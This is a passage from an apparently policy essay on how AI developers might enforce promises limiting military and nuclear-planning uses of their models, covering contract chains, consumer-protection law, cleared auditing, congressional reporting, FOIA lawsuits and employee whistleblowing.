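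Arguably nobody in this chain has broken the licence, since a human drafted the option. A clause that also covered the model's earlier work, like the broad one sketched above, would depend on each person passing on a label. If the information changes hands four times and the label has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each handover, the label reaches the planner about 66 per cent of the time.

The example is plausible. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* reports that the military is increasingly using AI in "left of launch" work, which means predicting an enemy's missile launches and preventing them by sabotage, cyber attack or air strike. A tool built for that purpose would also be useful to nuclear planners.

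Legal responsibility is also split along the chain of contracts. Tillipman explains that the developer's rights may come from a separate commercial agreement with the contractor. If the Pentagon misuses the tool, the developer may have a claim only against the contractor, which may have done nothing wrong and will not want to offend the Pentagon, its largest customer.

A contractor can also use a model to write a planning tool's code. The finished tool would contain any mistakes the model made, but it would not contain a model that anyone could monitor. According to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the Justice Department said the government's ban on Anthropic under section 3252 would not stop a contractor from using Claude under a general licence to write software for a national security system.

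The other designation suggests that tracing a model is at least possible. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that some contractors may now have to identify and report where they use Anthropic's products in government work, even indirectly. The purpose is to remove a supplier, but a developer could ask contractors to keep the same kind of record to enforce a nuclear limit.

### Enforcement from outside

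If a company broke a public promise about nuclear weapons, consumer protection law might apply. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices, and has done so against companies that broke their published privacy promises. The commission would have to show that the promise mattered to customers. Tillipman reports that a boycott of OpenAI over its Pentagon deal helped make Claude the most popular app in Apple's store, which is some evidence that military promises do matter to them.

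Proving the breach would be much harder, because the evidence would be classified and the government could try to keep it out of court. The commission is also part of the same government as the customer. State attorneys general are more independent but would have even less access to the evidence. A company that openly withdrew its promise before taking on nuclear work would probably not have deceived anyone.

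An external auditor with security clearances could read a random sample of sessions. If one session in 1,000 broke the limit, reading 1,000 would give the auditor about a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one breach, and reading 3,000 would give about a 95 per cent chance. But the Pentagon would decide which sessions the auditor could see, and its security agency took 18 months to vet Anthropic. The auditors required by the White House Accord have no stated duty to examine military use. The Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress and already reviews classified nuclear programmes, might be a better candidate, although it can only report a breach, not stop it.

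Congress could require the Pentagon to report regularly on which models it uses in nuclear planning and on any change to their terms. But such reports can be uninformative. Before using section 3252 against Anthropic, Hegseth had to determine that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. The California court noted that his letters notifying Congress did not describe any less intrusive measures the Pentagon had considered. A reporting law would work better if it listed the facts each report must contain. Members who read a classified report still could not tell the public what was in it.

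Journalists have obtained some of the missing information. In September, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) described records of the military's dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, which The Intercept had sued for. But freedom of information law exempts classified records, so such lawsuits are better at revealing what a contract permits than how nuclear staff use a model.

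Employees have had the quickest effect so far. Hundreds of workers at OpenAI and Google signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position, and Tillipman credits that pressure and the user boycott with OpenAI's contract changes of 2 March. Those employees were objecting to published wording, but anyone who learned of a secret nuclear use of AI through classified work could face prosecution for telling a reporter.

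Employees who see a breach could go to an inspector general or to Congress, but the laws that protect defence contractors' employees mainly cover reports of lawbreaking, serious mismanagement or danger to the public. Using a model to rank strike options might break the company's promise without breaking the law. A company could give these employees a cleared person to report to. At OpenAI that might be Caroline Zier, who now leads its limits on military AI, according to Broadband Breakfast. She has worked at the Pentagon, so she may recognise a nuclear use more readily than most, but some employees might prefer to complain about the Pentagon to someone who hasn't worked there.
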